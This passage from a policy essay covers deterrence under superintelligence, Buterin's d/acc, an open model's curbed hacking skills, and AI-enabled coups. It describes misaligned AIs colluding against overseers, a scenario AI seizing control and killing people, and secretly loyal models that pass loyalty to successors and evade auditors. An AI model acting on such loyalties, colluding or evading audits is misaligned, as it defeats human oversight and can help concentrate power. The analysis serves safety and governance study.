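Finally, the attacker could intercept the missiles. Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which would upset the balance that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once protected. Fearon thinks the other side has many ways around even an excellent shield. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields with them.

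### Which side has the better case

Fearon makes a strong case that no leader could be confident of escaping retaliation. The best reply is that if AI greatly accelerates science, an attacker might find new weaknesses faster than the defender can repair them. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. They add that some weaknesses may have no good repair in existing systems.

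Generous and colleagues agree with Fearon that the United States could probably keep the ability to retaliate if it prepared a wide variety of weapons and kept developing new ones. Fearon expects states to make this effort, while Generous and colleagues worry that existing institutions are too slow. Superintelligence therefore seems unlikely to end nuclear deterrence between states that adapt quickly, but it could end it for a state that relies on a few aging submarines.

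Adapting has its own dangers. Bombs hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident, or unauthorized people could get hold of them. Missiles that accept no instructions after launch are harder to hack, but nobody can call them back. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that the mere impression that a rival can find a country's weapons could undermine deterrence. A government that believed its weapons could be found might launch early in a crisis, even if Fearon is right and most of them would have survived.

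### When several states have superintelligence

MAIM cannot last indefinitely, and its designers do not expect it to. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off destabilizing projects for "some years", until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that if humanity ever attempts a recursion, it should do so under careful supervision and without the pressure of a race.

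If several states get superintelligence anyway, sabotage loses most of its purpose. There is no longer one project to stop, and each state can copy its finished models to many hidden sites and have the models defend themselves. States could still threaten to sabotage any rival that tried to jump far ahead again, but they would have to monitor more rivals, each better defended. With five AI powers, ten pairs of states could misread each other, compared with one pair when there are only two powers.

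Deterrence might then depend on retaliation instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues in which rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully because each threatens to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Hidden copies would help, since a state that lost its main data centers could still strike back if it had enough chips left to run the copies. But the victim would have to know who attacked it, and Mueller points out that cyberattacks and sabotage can be hard to trace.

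Experts also disagree about whether delay is desirable. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. MAIM would lengthen that period. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. A delay is more useful if governments spend it on inspections and on nuclear forces that can survive new technology. They would need to begin that work before the standoff starts, because changes to warheads and submarines take so long.

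## Buterin's programme for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin would use any time gained from a standoff to build technology that protects people without threatening anyone else, such as air-cleaning systems, secure software and personal AI that warns its owner about manipulation. He calls this programme d/acc. "Acc" stands for acceleration, and "d" mainly for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

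### What d/acc would speed up

Buterin introduced the idea in an essay in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. He agreed with Andreessen that technology has made life much better and that delaying it does serious harm. But he doubted that companies seeking profit would develop the right technologies, and he thought superintelligent AI could end humanity. Rob Wiblin joked in an interview for 80,000 Hours that the essay might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account warning of extinction from AI had shared approvingly. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that it combines many ideas that people often think are in tension.

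Buterin sorts defensive technologies into four kinds:

| Kind of defense | Protects against | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | War and broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local production of necessities |
| Biological | Natural and engineered diseases | Air filtering, rapid tests, vaccines that people can make locally |
| Cyber | Hacking and theft | Isolated programs, security chips, zero-knowledge proofs |
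| Information | Fraud and manipulation | Scam warnings, prediction markets, crowd-sourced fact checks |

Buterin separates cyber defense from information defense by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who empties a stranger's account is an attacker, but people often disagree about who is spreading falsehoods.

d/acc builds on differential technology development, which Bostrom proposed in 2002 and researchers at Oxford developed further in 2022. The idea is that the order of inventions matters, so people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Buterin adds the condition that the defenses should not need a powerful central authority to run them. He admits that many technologies are hard to classify. For example, satellite internet kept Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion, but an invading army could use it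 too.

### Why the defenses should be decentralized

Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the program by asking what would happen without each of its parts. Without the preference for defense, it would spread every technology as fast as possible, which is close to "effective accelerationism" (e/acc). That might stop one group from ruling everyone. But if attack stays easy, disaster is always possible, and someone can offer to protect everyone else and then never give up that role.

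In a centralized defense, such as Bostrom's surveillance system, the center can itself be dangerous. Buterin's example is Covid, which he thinks may have come from virus research that several governments funded. Covid's origin is unsettled, but the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk is a clear case of a government accidentally releasing a pathogen. Buterin also blames centralized expertise for how slowly the World Health Organization accepted that Covid spreads through the air.

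A third option is to slow technology down in general. Buterin objects that this would sacrifice enormous benefits and reward whoever cheated. He grants that slowing down can work in particular cases, such as nuclear nonproliferation.

In 2023 Buterin ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather let a single group monopolize advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. He varied the group, and a majority preferred the delay in every poll. The respondents were his online followers, so they probably distrust central authority more than most people do.

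Buterin illustrates success with an imagined epidemic in 2042. Pocket air testers get an update for the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and instructions for making a vaccine in any modern clinic are due within weeks. Nobody imposes a lockdown. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers sound an alarm and stay home when they test positive, which is enough because most buildings already filter their air. By May 2026, in Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, he was discussing "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

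### Does everyone else stand still?

The imagined epidemic leaves decades to prepare, but critics worried about AI safety told Buterin that there might be only a few years. In July 2025 he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario with such a short timeline. In its darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and then kills nearly everyone.

Vitalik Buterin's main objection is that Consensus-1 gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses hardly change. The same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he argues that a world capable of this should also be able to protect itself much better than today's world can. People can therefore influence whether the leading AI can easily defeat everyone else, and they do not have to rely only on making sure that it is benevolent.

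Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a repost of the essay, that he saw no contradiction. The cures exist in the scenario, but nearly all of them come from the AIs of two huge projects, one American and one Chinese, which have absorbed or crushed their competitors. When these AIs make a deal with each other, the rest of the world has nothing comparable.

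This defends the scenario's consistency well, but it also supports part of Buterin's point, because the defeat now depends on nearly all AI development merging into two projects, which governments could try to prevent. Buterin concludes that racing to give one well-meaning laboratory a decisive lead is more dangerous than it looks, and that sharing AI widely enough to keep others close behind is safer. He still wants superintelligence to arrive more slowly, and does not think publishing a model justifies speeding up frontier development.

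Keeping a balance would take constant work, as Buterin knows from Ethereum. More than 70% of the computers that secure that network once ran the same program, and its share fell below 45% because people campaigned to reduce it. Buterin fears that with superintelligence, the strongest system might improve itself so quickly that no campaign could restore the balance.

### Who controls physical security

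Buterin's pandemic defenses depend on three conditions, and he thinks one of them, local control of physical security, may or may not be met. Some countries have a national police force and others have many local ones, but all will have to rebuild their security for a world with AI. They could all buy the same company's system, or use open-source technology that local engineers maintain.

Kokotajlo thinks local control could prevent a sudden total victory but would not win the war that followed. Even if France's power grid resisted every hack, France would still face a robot army built by the American and Chinese economies. Lukas Finnveden similarly doubted that the AI police forces of American cities could hold out against an AI-run national military.

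Several companies could supply the military, so that no single AI controlled it. Finnveden worried that the companies' AIs might all be misaligned and join forces. Tom Davidson replied that such a conspiracy would be fragile, because any member could report the others in return for a reward that courts would protect. Finnveden thought people probably would not offer a large enough reward, and might be unable to tell which AI was lying.

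If alignment succeeds, collusion among the AIs is much less likely. Using several suppliers then protects mainly against tampering with one of them, but not against a government that gives all of them the same order.

### Defenses that fail separately

Buterin is more hopeful that no attacker could hack every defense at once, partly because he expects software to favor defenders eventually. He adds that the chips have to be trustworthy too, and points to IRIS, a project to make hardware easier to verify. He expects factories for critical parts to build checks into each step.

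Variety also matters because a single flaw in a shared system can disable everyone who uses it. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in airports and hospitals. This was an accident, and the company withdrew the update within hours, whereas an attacker would have tried to make the damage permanent.

But many separate systems are harder to maintain well. Suppose 1,000 towns each run their own defenses, and a hacker has a 10% chance of breaking into each one. The hacker would break into about 100 towns, but would have practically no chance of breaking into all of them. If the towns instead shared a much better system that the hacker had only a 1% chance of breaking, the average loss would be ten towns, but there would be a 1% chance of losing all 1,000. Decentralization therefore insures against losing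 every town at once, though it may mean more losses in ordinary years. The hospitals and water companies that are slow to repair their software today would need help running their own defenses, perhaps from AI that maintains each system separately.

### Personal AI against manipulation

An attacker could also persuade people that they need no defenses, or that anyone who builds them is a criminal. One reader of Buterin's reply guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare for an attack even without such persuasion, and that an AI could lower that share by making preparation look ridiculous.

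Buterin's two proposed remedies are a more fragmented internet, in which no single network reaches everybody, and personal AI that runs on people's own devices and acts only in their interests. An early example of such AI is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Buterin hopes that a person facing a superintelligent persuader would have a slightly less capable AI to help them analyze what the persuader says. If there is too little time to equip everybody, he would start with politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult several AIs.

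He also likes tools that groups can use together, such as Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that attaches corrections to misleading posts. A correction appears only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so one faction cannot push it through by voting in large numbers.

Kokotajlo asks who would make the trustworthy adviser. In *AI 2027*, no other American company has an AI close to the leader's, the Chinese project's AI is also misaligned, and American officials would not trust a Chinese adviser. This is a serious problem if one project is far ahead. When several developers are only months apart, as in 2026, people can at least ask systems from different companies and compare the answers.

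A weaker adviser may be able to help without winning the argument, by suggesting that the user wait a week, check a claim with someone in person, or ask what the other side gains. This works well against scams, which usually depend on haste, but less well when the user really must decide within the hour. The adviser could also be the manipulator. Running it at home stops the company from secretly changing it or reading the conversations, but doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty left by its original training.

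### Hardening targets or hunting attackers

Buterin wants most new defenses to "armor the sheep" instead of trying to "hunt down all the wolves". Finding every attacker requires watching everyone, and in a world of several powers, each would fear the others' surveillance. A powerful AI might also take over a central surveillance and policing system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. An air filter is much harder to use as a weapon, and it works even if nobody knows who the attacker is.

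*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025) objects that defense has usually depended on the threat of retaliation. No country can physically stop every bomb, and the essay suggests that physics may be the reason. It also notes that a large group can build everything a small group can and more, so decentralized defenders may always be weaker than a centralized attacker.

This is probably right about direct hits from large weapons, since no armor will save a building from a nuclear bomb. But a society can limit the harm that follows. Buterin argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supply chains, so communities that can produce their own food and power would save many lives. The threat of retaliation also doesn't stop an attacker who is unafraid of it. The point about large groups is harder to answer, because small communities would need either allies or conditions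 in which defense takes far fewer resources than attack.

Any gap in the defenses is another problem. Buterin's arguments about disease do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones, for example, which *AI 2027* predicts will exist by 2029, though he is as hopeful about defending against them as against mirror life. A capable attacker would probably combine several weapons and might spend years weakening the defenses first. Protecting some targets may still leave too many others exposed, so Buterin's call for "a larger share" of this kind of defense, which leaves room for some policing, is easier to support than relying on it alone.

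### Liability for hacked machines

People have little reason to protect a computer if somebody else suffers when it is hacked. Buterin would change this through legal liability for harm caused with AI, which would fall mainly on users because they decide what the AI does. This would also encourage AI that follows a person's intentions over AI that acts by itself. Many users could not pay for the damage from a disaster, so he also considers liability for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service.

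More unusually, he proposes holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe. A laboratory whose hacked DNA printer made a pathogen would then be liable for its poor security. This would address the problem that Murphy and Stone found in companies whose customers bear the cost of a breach.

But a company with $10 million can lose only $10 million, even if its computers help cause $1 billion of damage. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, since insurers would charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. After the worst disasters, there might be no courts left to award damages. Lawsuits are also unlikely to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a catastrophe involving superintelligence.

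### A pause button for chips

Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Large AI chips, but not ordinary laptops, would contain a small trusted component that needed three new signatures every week. Each signature would come from a different international body, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would not name particular devices. The cryptocurrency site Bitcoinist quotes Buterin as saying there would therefore be "no practical way" to approve one machine without approving all of them. This is meant to stop governments from exempting their own armies.

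Buterin prefers this to limits based on training cost. California's 2024 bill SB-1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train its capable V3 model.

Like the chip cap in the 2025 draft agreement, the pause would weaken as algorithms improved. At the same threefold yearly rate, better algorithms would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. A pause of one or two years would be over by then, and Buterin presents it only as a way to gain time. The pause would work much better before anyone had superintelligence, because models that had already been trained could keep running on the remaining chips. It would also shut down most of the defenders' AI.

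Governments might not build the pause button. Each of the three bodies would have enormous bargaining power, because it could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. An army could also try to make its own chips without the component. In his July reply, Buterin wrote that military exemptions "must not be allowed", because they could leave only the most dangerous developers still advancing.

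### What people have built and funded

d/acc began as one person's essay, but it has attracted people from many fields. Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024), in *d/acc closing panel*, ended a one-day meeting in November 2024 on topics including cryptography, biological defense, brain technology and physical resilience.

Some of the programme's earliest money came from a joke cryptocurrency named after a dog breed, whose makers sent Buterin a huge quantity of it in 2021 without asking. He gave coins worth about $1 billion on paper to CryptoRelief, an Indian Covid charity, which later returned $100 million for him to spend on related research. That money went to Balvi, a fund for vaccines, air quality, testing and early detection of epidemics. Balvi requires the projects it funds to be open source.

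Start-up investors have also backed defensive technology. In 2024 Entrepreneurs First, based in London, opened def/acc, a program for founders who want to build defensive companies. In October 2025 Valthos, which makes software for detecting and countering biological threats, announced that it had raised $30 million.

The largest promise is from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", but did not say how it would divide the money or how quickly it would spend it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview for Project Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

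Governments have mostly spent less. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency budgeted £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, and the country's AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million in grants for making society more resilient to AI. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid $8.5 million to the three winners of a contest for AI that repairs software. The organizers planted flaws in software, and the finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. Finalists had to publish their tools for anyone to use, which is very close to what Buterin wants.

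These sums are small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large technology companies spend each year on chips and data centers. Most of the money goes to research and start-ups. Putting filters in millions of buildings would cost far more, and somebody would have to maintain them.

### Paying for defenses that everyone shares

A company can charge for a lock, but it is hard to charge for preventing an epidemic, because prevention benefits everyone, including people who did not pay. Economists call such benefits public goods, and markets usually supply too little of them. The problem is worse for decentralized defense, because a company that gives away its designs and controls no bottleneck has fewer ways to earn money. Buterin wrote in January 2025 that most of the leading projects in d/acc's fields were still proprietary.

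He has helped to develop a partial answer called quadratic funding, which gives much more weight to broad support than to one rich donor. People donate to the projects they like, and a common pool tops up each project's total to the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project that receives $1 from each of 100 people gets (100 × √1)², or $10,000, while one that receives $100 from a single person gets (√100)², or $100. If the pool is too small, every project gets proportionally less.

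Critics say this rewards popularity, so an app that people see every day gets money while the obscure code underneath it gets nothing, even though a flaw there may be far more dangerous. Buterin's newer scheme, "deep funding", asks jurors narrower questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a particular program. AI models estimate the answers to questions that no juror considered, and the models that agree best with the jurors get the most weight. In support of narrower questions, Buterin cites a study in which people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000, which suggests that people are bad at judging value on a large scale.

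Neither method was designed for national defense, and cryptocurrency communities are a favorable place to try them. Secrecy would be a particular problem, since jurors cannot compare the value of fixes for flaws that nobody may describe in public.

### Tools that attackers can use

Defensive research can also help attackers. For example, if a laboratory makes a virus more contagious in order to design a vaccine, an attacker could use that virus. This risk is small for air cleaning but large for a published list of software flaws, so knowing that a project is defensive is not enough to decide whether to fund or publish it.

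Spreading AI itself is harder to judge. Buterin wants many people to have capable models so that no attacker gets too far ahead, but some of those people will be attackers. A commenter on his reply pointed out that hobbyists already strip the safeguards from many open models, and worried that a future breakthrough might need very little computing power.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced a model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* in October 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by November 4. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing an open model that pushed the limits of AI hacking, so it removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises in which the model learned by trial and error, but kept general programming.

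Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test on exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3, probably because finding flaws depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. They did keep the model below DeepSeek's, so an attacker who already had DeepSeek's model gained little from Moonshot's release.

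Leaving material out of training may protect for longer than teaching a model to refuse, because the model then has no hidden skill to unlock. NIST, the US standards institute, reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when American and British government evaluators asked it to. On average, it completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Anyone with hacking data and enough computing power can still train omitted material back into an open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

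The cuts also hurt defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Those organizations need a model that is good at finding flaws, which is much of what the company tried to remove. China's government faces the same difficulty with the export controls it proposed in October 2026. AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict tools that find vulnerabilities.

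## When the protectors seize power

Moonshot tried to protect the public by weakening its model before releasing it. A developer can also keep its strongest model to itself, which protects people from misuse by others but not by the developer. Most of the stronger defenses, unlike air filters, can likewise be abused by whoever controls them. A system that can find any hidden weapons laboratory can also find any dissident, and one that can shut down every rogue AI can also shut down the AI that a newspaper or a parliament relies on.

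Solving alignment does not remove the danger of a power grab, because an intent-aligned AI does what the person in charge of it wants. If that person is a president who wants to cancel an election, an AI that helps is working correctly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) notes that superintelligence might let its owner forcibly stop every other AI program, and warns that it could also enable "snap coups", in which whoever controls it overturns the existing political and military authorities. So an owner strong enough to carry out the pivotal act that Herd describes could probably overthrow its own country's constitution too.

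### Why coups have needed many people

The most detailed study of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like weapons design, hacking and political strategy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had one. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too, so a plotter has trouble recruiting anybody.

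Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With only ten people, it is about 90%. Real soldiers influence each other's decisions. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening, but even a few battalions contain hundreds of people who can refuse.

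AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. First, a leader could openly replace people with AI that obeys only that leader, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. They expect resistance, especially in armed forces, but they also expect leaders to push for it and crises to weaken scrutiny. In one of their examples, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority.

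Second, an AI could have a secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses this term for a model that somebody has deliberately made to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its users or auditors. The paper mentions a milder case from July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. If AI trains its own successors, an executive might have to order the loyalty only once, and each generation could pass it on to the next, eventually including systems that an army buys.

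Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the best AI. They could use it to hack an army's robots, dismantle checks on their power through apparently legal steps, or build their own weapons. Raising a private army used to take so many workers and so much time that governments would notice. Davidson and colleagues think a single project's AI could put more thought into military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and robots could do the manufacturing.

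Exclusive access can also last, because a small lead may grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, the leader pulls further ahead even if everyone follows the same path. Suppose two countries follow the same curve one year apart, and output is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is when the leader's output would become infinite if nothing slowed it. Ten years before T, the leader produces 10% more than the follower. One year before T, it produces twice as much. No economy can grow like this forever, but the leader could use the years when it is far ahead to write regulations that keep it there.

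### Project Prometheus

Davidson and colleagues show how the three dangers could combine in an invented story set in 2030:

1. The US government merges advanced AI development into one project, Prometheus, and gives a scientist named Nathan Reeves broad authority over it.
2. Once the AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him.
3. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn superintelligence into a weapon. His AI adviser, which nobody else can use, suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.
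4. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty to the next. Outside testers find nothing, because Prometheus is far ahead of everyone else.
5. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that all contain the hidden loyalty.
6. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

Reeves starts out with a defensible reason for acting, much like someone who carries out a pivotal act to save the world. He does not want to rule at first, so screening applicants for ambition might not have kept him out. The best chance to stop him came in the second step, while human researchers could still have noticed what he was doing and reported it.

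The story assumes that nobody outside Prometheus has comparable AI and that secret loyalties are easier to hide than to find. Davidson and colleagues are unsure about the second, since detection methods will improve too. Governments can still decide whether the first holds. A rival laboratory with equally good AI could have tested the drones before the army bought them.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

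The most direct safeguard is to train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, but this could make defense slower or less reliable. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may each call the other's orders illegal, and a missile defense system cannot wait for a court to decide. Davidson and colleagues considered training AI to defer to a committee that interprets its rules, but the committee could then use the AI to stage a coup itself.

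Refusal by many copies of one model is also a weaker safeguard than refusal by many soldiers. A plotter has to win over the soldiers one by one, but a justification that persuades one copy will probably persuade them all. If a model refuses 99% of improper requests and a plotter can try 100 independent justifications, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. Recording every attempt would help if someone independent read the records.

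Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, thinks relying on a model's good character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he points out that a human official can go home, read the news and realize what the work is for, while an AI in a classified facility knows only what its operators show it. He also doesn't want AI to decide for itself when to leak secrets, and he expects heavy pressure for models that refuse less in classified work.

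These are good reasons not to rely on refusal alone, but a narrow rule might have few downsides. Davidson and colleagues suggest that fully autonomous weapons could be barred from ever firing on their own country's citizens, so that only human soldiers could respond to a human uprising. The weapons could still fight a foreign army or a rogue AI. The rule would make it harder to stop domestic terrorists with their own drones, and a president could try to get around it by calling protesters foreign agents.

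### Auditing for hidden loyalties

Auditors cannot yet reliably find secret loyalties in AI models. Kwon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained small models to favor a particular actor under narrow conditions. Auditors with realistic resources who could only question the models failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for.

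Superintelligence might make audits for secret loyalties much better, and these audits have a narrower target than a search for every kind of misalignment. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Dave Banerjee estimates that auditors should worry most about roughly 25 people, mainly heads of AI companies and senior officials. Including everyone with access to the training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test whether a model treats any of them unusually well. They could also read messages sent to AI researchers, since a human has to give the original order. But the most likely culprits are senior executives, who may control the message records.

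If a thorough audit takes six weeks and competitors are three months behind, the developer gives up almost half its lead. Developers also keep training models after release, so the models would need repeated audits. And auditors need access to the model's inner workings, its training data and the code behind it, which gives spies more people to bribe or hack.

Some checks take much less work. Davidson and colleagues suggest taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model and storing it in several safe places. Anyone running the model could then confirm in minutes that it is the one the auditors examined. This would detect later tampering, but not a loyalty the model already had when the fingerprint was taken.

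### Shared access and several suppliers

Sharing AI more widely makes a coup harder, because other people can use it to detect and resist one. It also gives more people a chance to misuse it. Davidson and colleagues would therefore share some abilities much more widely than others:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Designing weapons | A limited group, with several government bodies overseeing it |
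| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then others |
| AI research | Employees and auditors |
| Political and other strategy | The public if possible, otherwise many groups, including every political party |

A parliament that uses a company's AI through the company's own computers cannot easily leak the model, but the company can cut off its access when a coup begins. Giving parliament its own copy lets it keep using the AI, but also gives thieves another place to steal the model from.

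Barak notes that legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, and wants overseers, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI as well. Officials can't hide wrongdoing from an AI monitor by burying it in documents. People can erase the monitor's memory after an inspection, so a government might show the monitor secrets that it would never show a human inspector. This oversight need not slow defense much, because the monitor can review decisions after the military has acted.

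Armed forces could also buy AI from several companies, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's models does not affect every weapon. Banerjee expects this to work fairly well, since one person is unlikely to have corrupted every company's models, and the models can check each other. But part of the army would have to run on second-best AI. That is tolerable when the companies' models are close in ability, but Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no equally capable models to check its own.

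Splitting a robot army among several suppliers protects less when attack has a large advantage. If three suppliers each provide a third of the robots and one third is disloyal, the other two can defeat it in a long fight. But if the side that strikes first wins, the disloyal third may disable the others before they can respond.

A leader who wants to seize power could try to remove all these safeguards first. Davidson and colleagues answer that some, such as contract terms, can't be changed without another party's agreement, and that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would never look for a way around a safeguard. Even powerful people have a reason to support strong rules while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. That reason weakens as the likely winners become obvious, so it is better to make the rules early.

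### The case for a single guardian

Some people accept the risk of tyranny because they think the alternative is worse. Suppose AI lets almost anyone build a weapon that no defense can stop, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" example. The only protection would be to keep the weapon from spreading, which would require an authority much stronger than everyone it polices.

Supporters of this view think the authority could remove AI's dangerous abilities and let everyone else use the rest, for instance to develop medicines. They also argue that people might live well even under fairly selfish rulers. If the world economy grew to 100 times its present size, 1% of output would equal everything the world produces today, so a few moderately generous members of the ruling group could support everyone.

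Whether a single guardian is safer than shared power depends largely on how long the danger would last. Suppose that sharing power carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, while a single guardian carries a one-time 20% risk of permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the guardian is safer only if the dangerous period lasts more than about 11 years. If good defenses were ready after five years, sharing power would be safer, with a total risk of about 10%. These percentages are invented, and anybody who thinks extinction is much worse than tyranny would accept a guardian even if the dangerous period were shorter.

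One reply is that a single ruler is a single point of failure. Davidson and colleagues warn that if a government and its army depend on one AI project, any hidden loyalty or security flaw could be in every system they use. Nobody outside the project would have good enough AI to check, and its own auditors might be using AI with the same loyalty. Concentrating power removes many potential attackers, but a thief, a spy or a misaligned AI would then need to capture only one organization to control everything.

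Another reply is that the abuse could be permanent. Every past dictator needed soldiers, officials and workers, and eventually died. A ruler with loyal AI would need none of these people, and the AI could pursue the ruler's goals indefinitely, even after the ruler's death. If the coup happened in the country leading in AI, the ruler might dominate other countries too.

The hope for generous rulers is fragile for the same reason. Governments that live on oil money are often less accountable than those that depend on taxpayers, and the same could happen to a government that lived on taxes from AI companies. The generous members of a ruling group would also have to keep some power of their own, or the ruler could replace them with AI. Supporters suggest that these members could threaten retaliation with superweapons, but that would replace the single guardian with a small nuclear-style standoff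 inside the government.

Concentrated power does not automatically lead to permanent rule. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely shared access guarantees safety, and that anyone predicting permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available remedies would fail. Davidson and colleagues offer the explanation that loyal AI could replace soldiers who refuse orders, officials who resign and workers who strike. This argument is much more convincing for a world with capable robots than for one where people still run the power stations.

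The case for a guardian is therefore strongest for cheap weapons that nobody can stop, which may include some pathogens. It is weak for software, where defenders may eventually gain the advantage. This favors controlling particular AI abilities rather than all advanced AI. Barak similarly wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks.

### Coalitions and divided control

Several people or countries could share the guardian's powers so that none can use them alone. Suppose five officials hold keys to a country's autonomous weapons, and each has an independent 5% chance of supporting a coup. If any one official can give the order, the chance that at least one would support a coup is about 23%. If any three have to agree, the chance that at least three would is about 0.1%.

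This need not cause much delay. If each official has a 90% chance of answering within a minute, all five will answer in time only 59% of the time, but at least three will 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that the officials act independently, but five people appointed by the same president may all support that president. Choosing them from different parties, courts and branches of the armed forces would reduce that risk.

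Some attacks leave less than a minute to respond. A government could let AI do certain things immediately, such as shooting down incoming missiles or repairing its own software, and require several signatures for anything that would help a coup. Davidson and colleagues also recommend an off switch for autonomous weapons that is wired in separately, so that it works even if the AI doesn't comply. An enemy who found the switch could turn off the country's defenses, so securing it would matter as much as securing the weapons.

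Countries can divide control too. Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which the United States and Britain agreed that neither would use an atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, before the bombing of Japan. After the war, the US Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation, and Britain gave up its veto in 1948. The United States had the factories and no longer needed Britain. A coalition to control superintelligence would last longer if each member had something the others could not easily replace, such as chip factories or its own data centers.

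A coalition can also become a cartel. Two governments that jointly prevented everyone else from building superintelligence would restrain each other, but other countries would have little say. If the two governments merged their AI projects to save money, they would lose the ability to check each other's work. Davidson and colleagues prefer to avoid a single project unless it is needed to reduce other risks. If one has to exist, they want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee it, and several organizations to sell access to its AI.

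### Stronger models inside the companies

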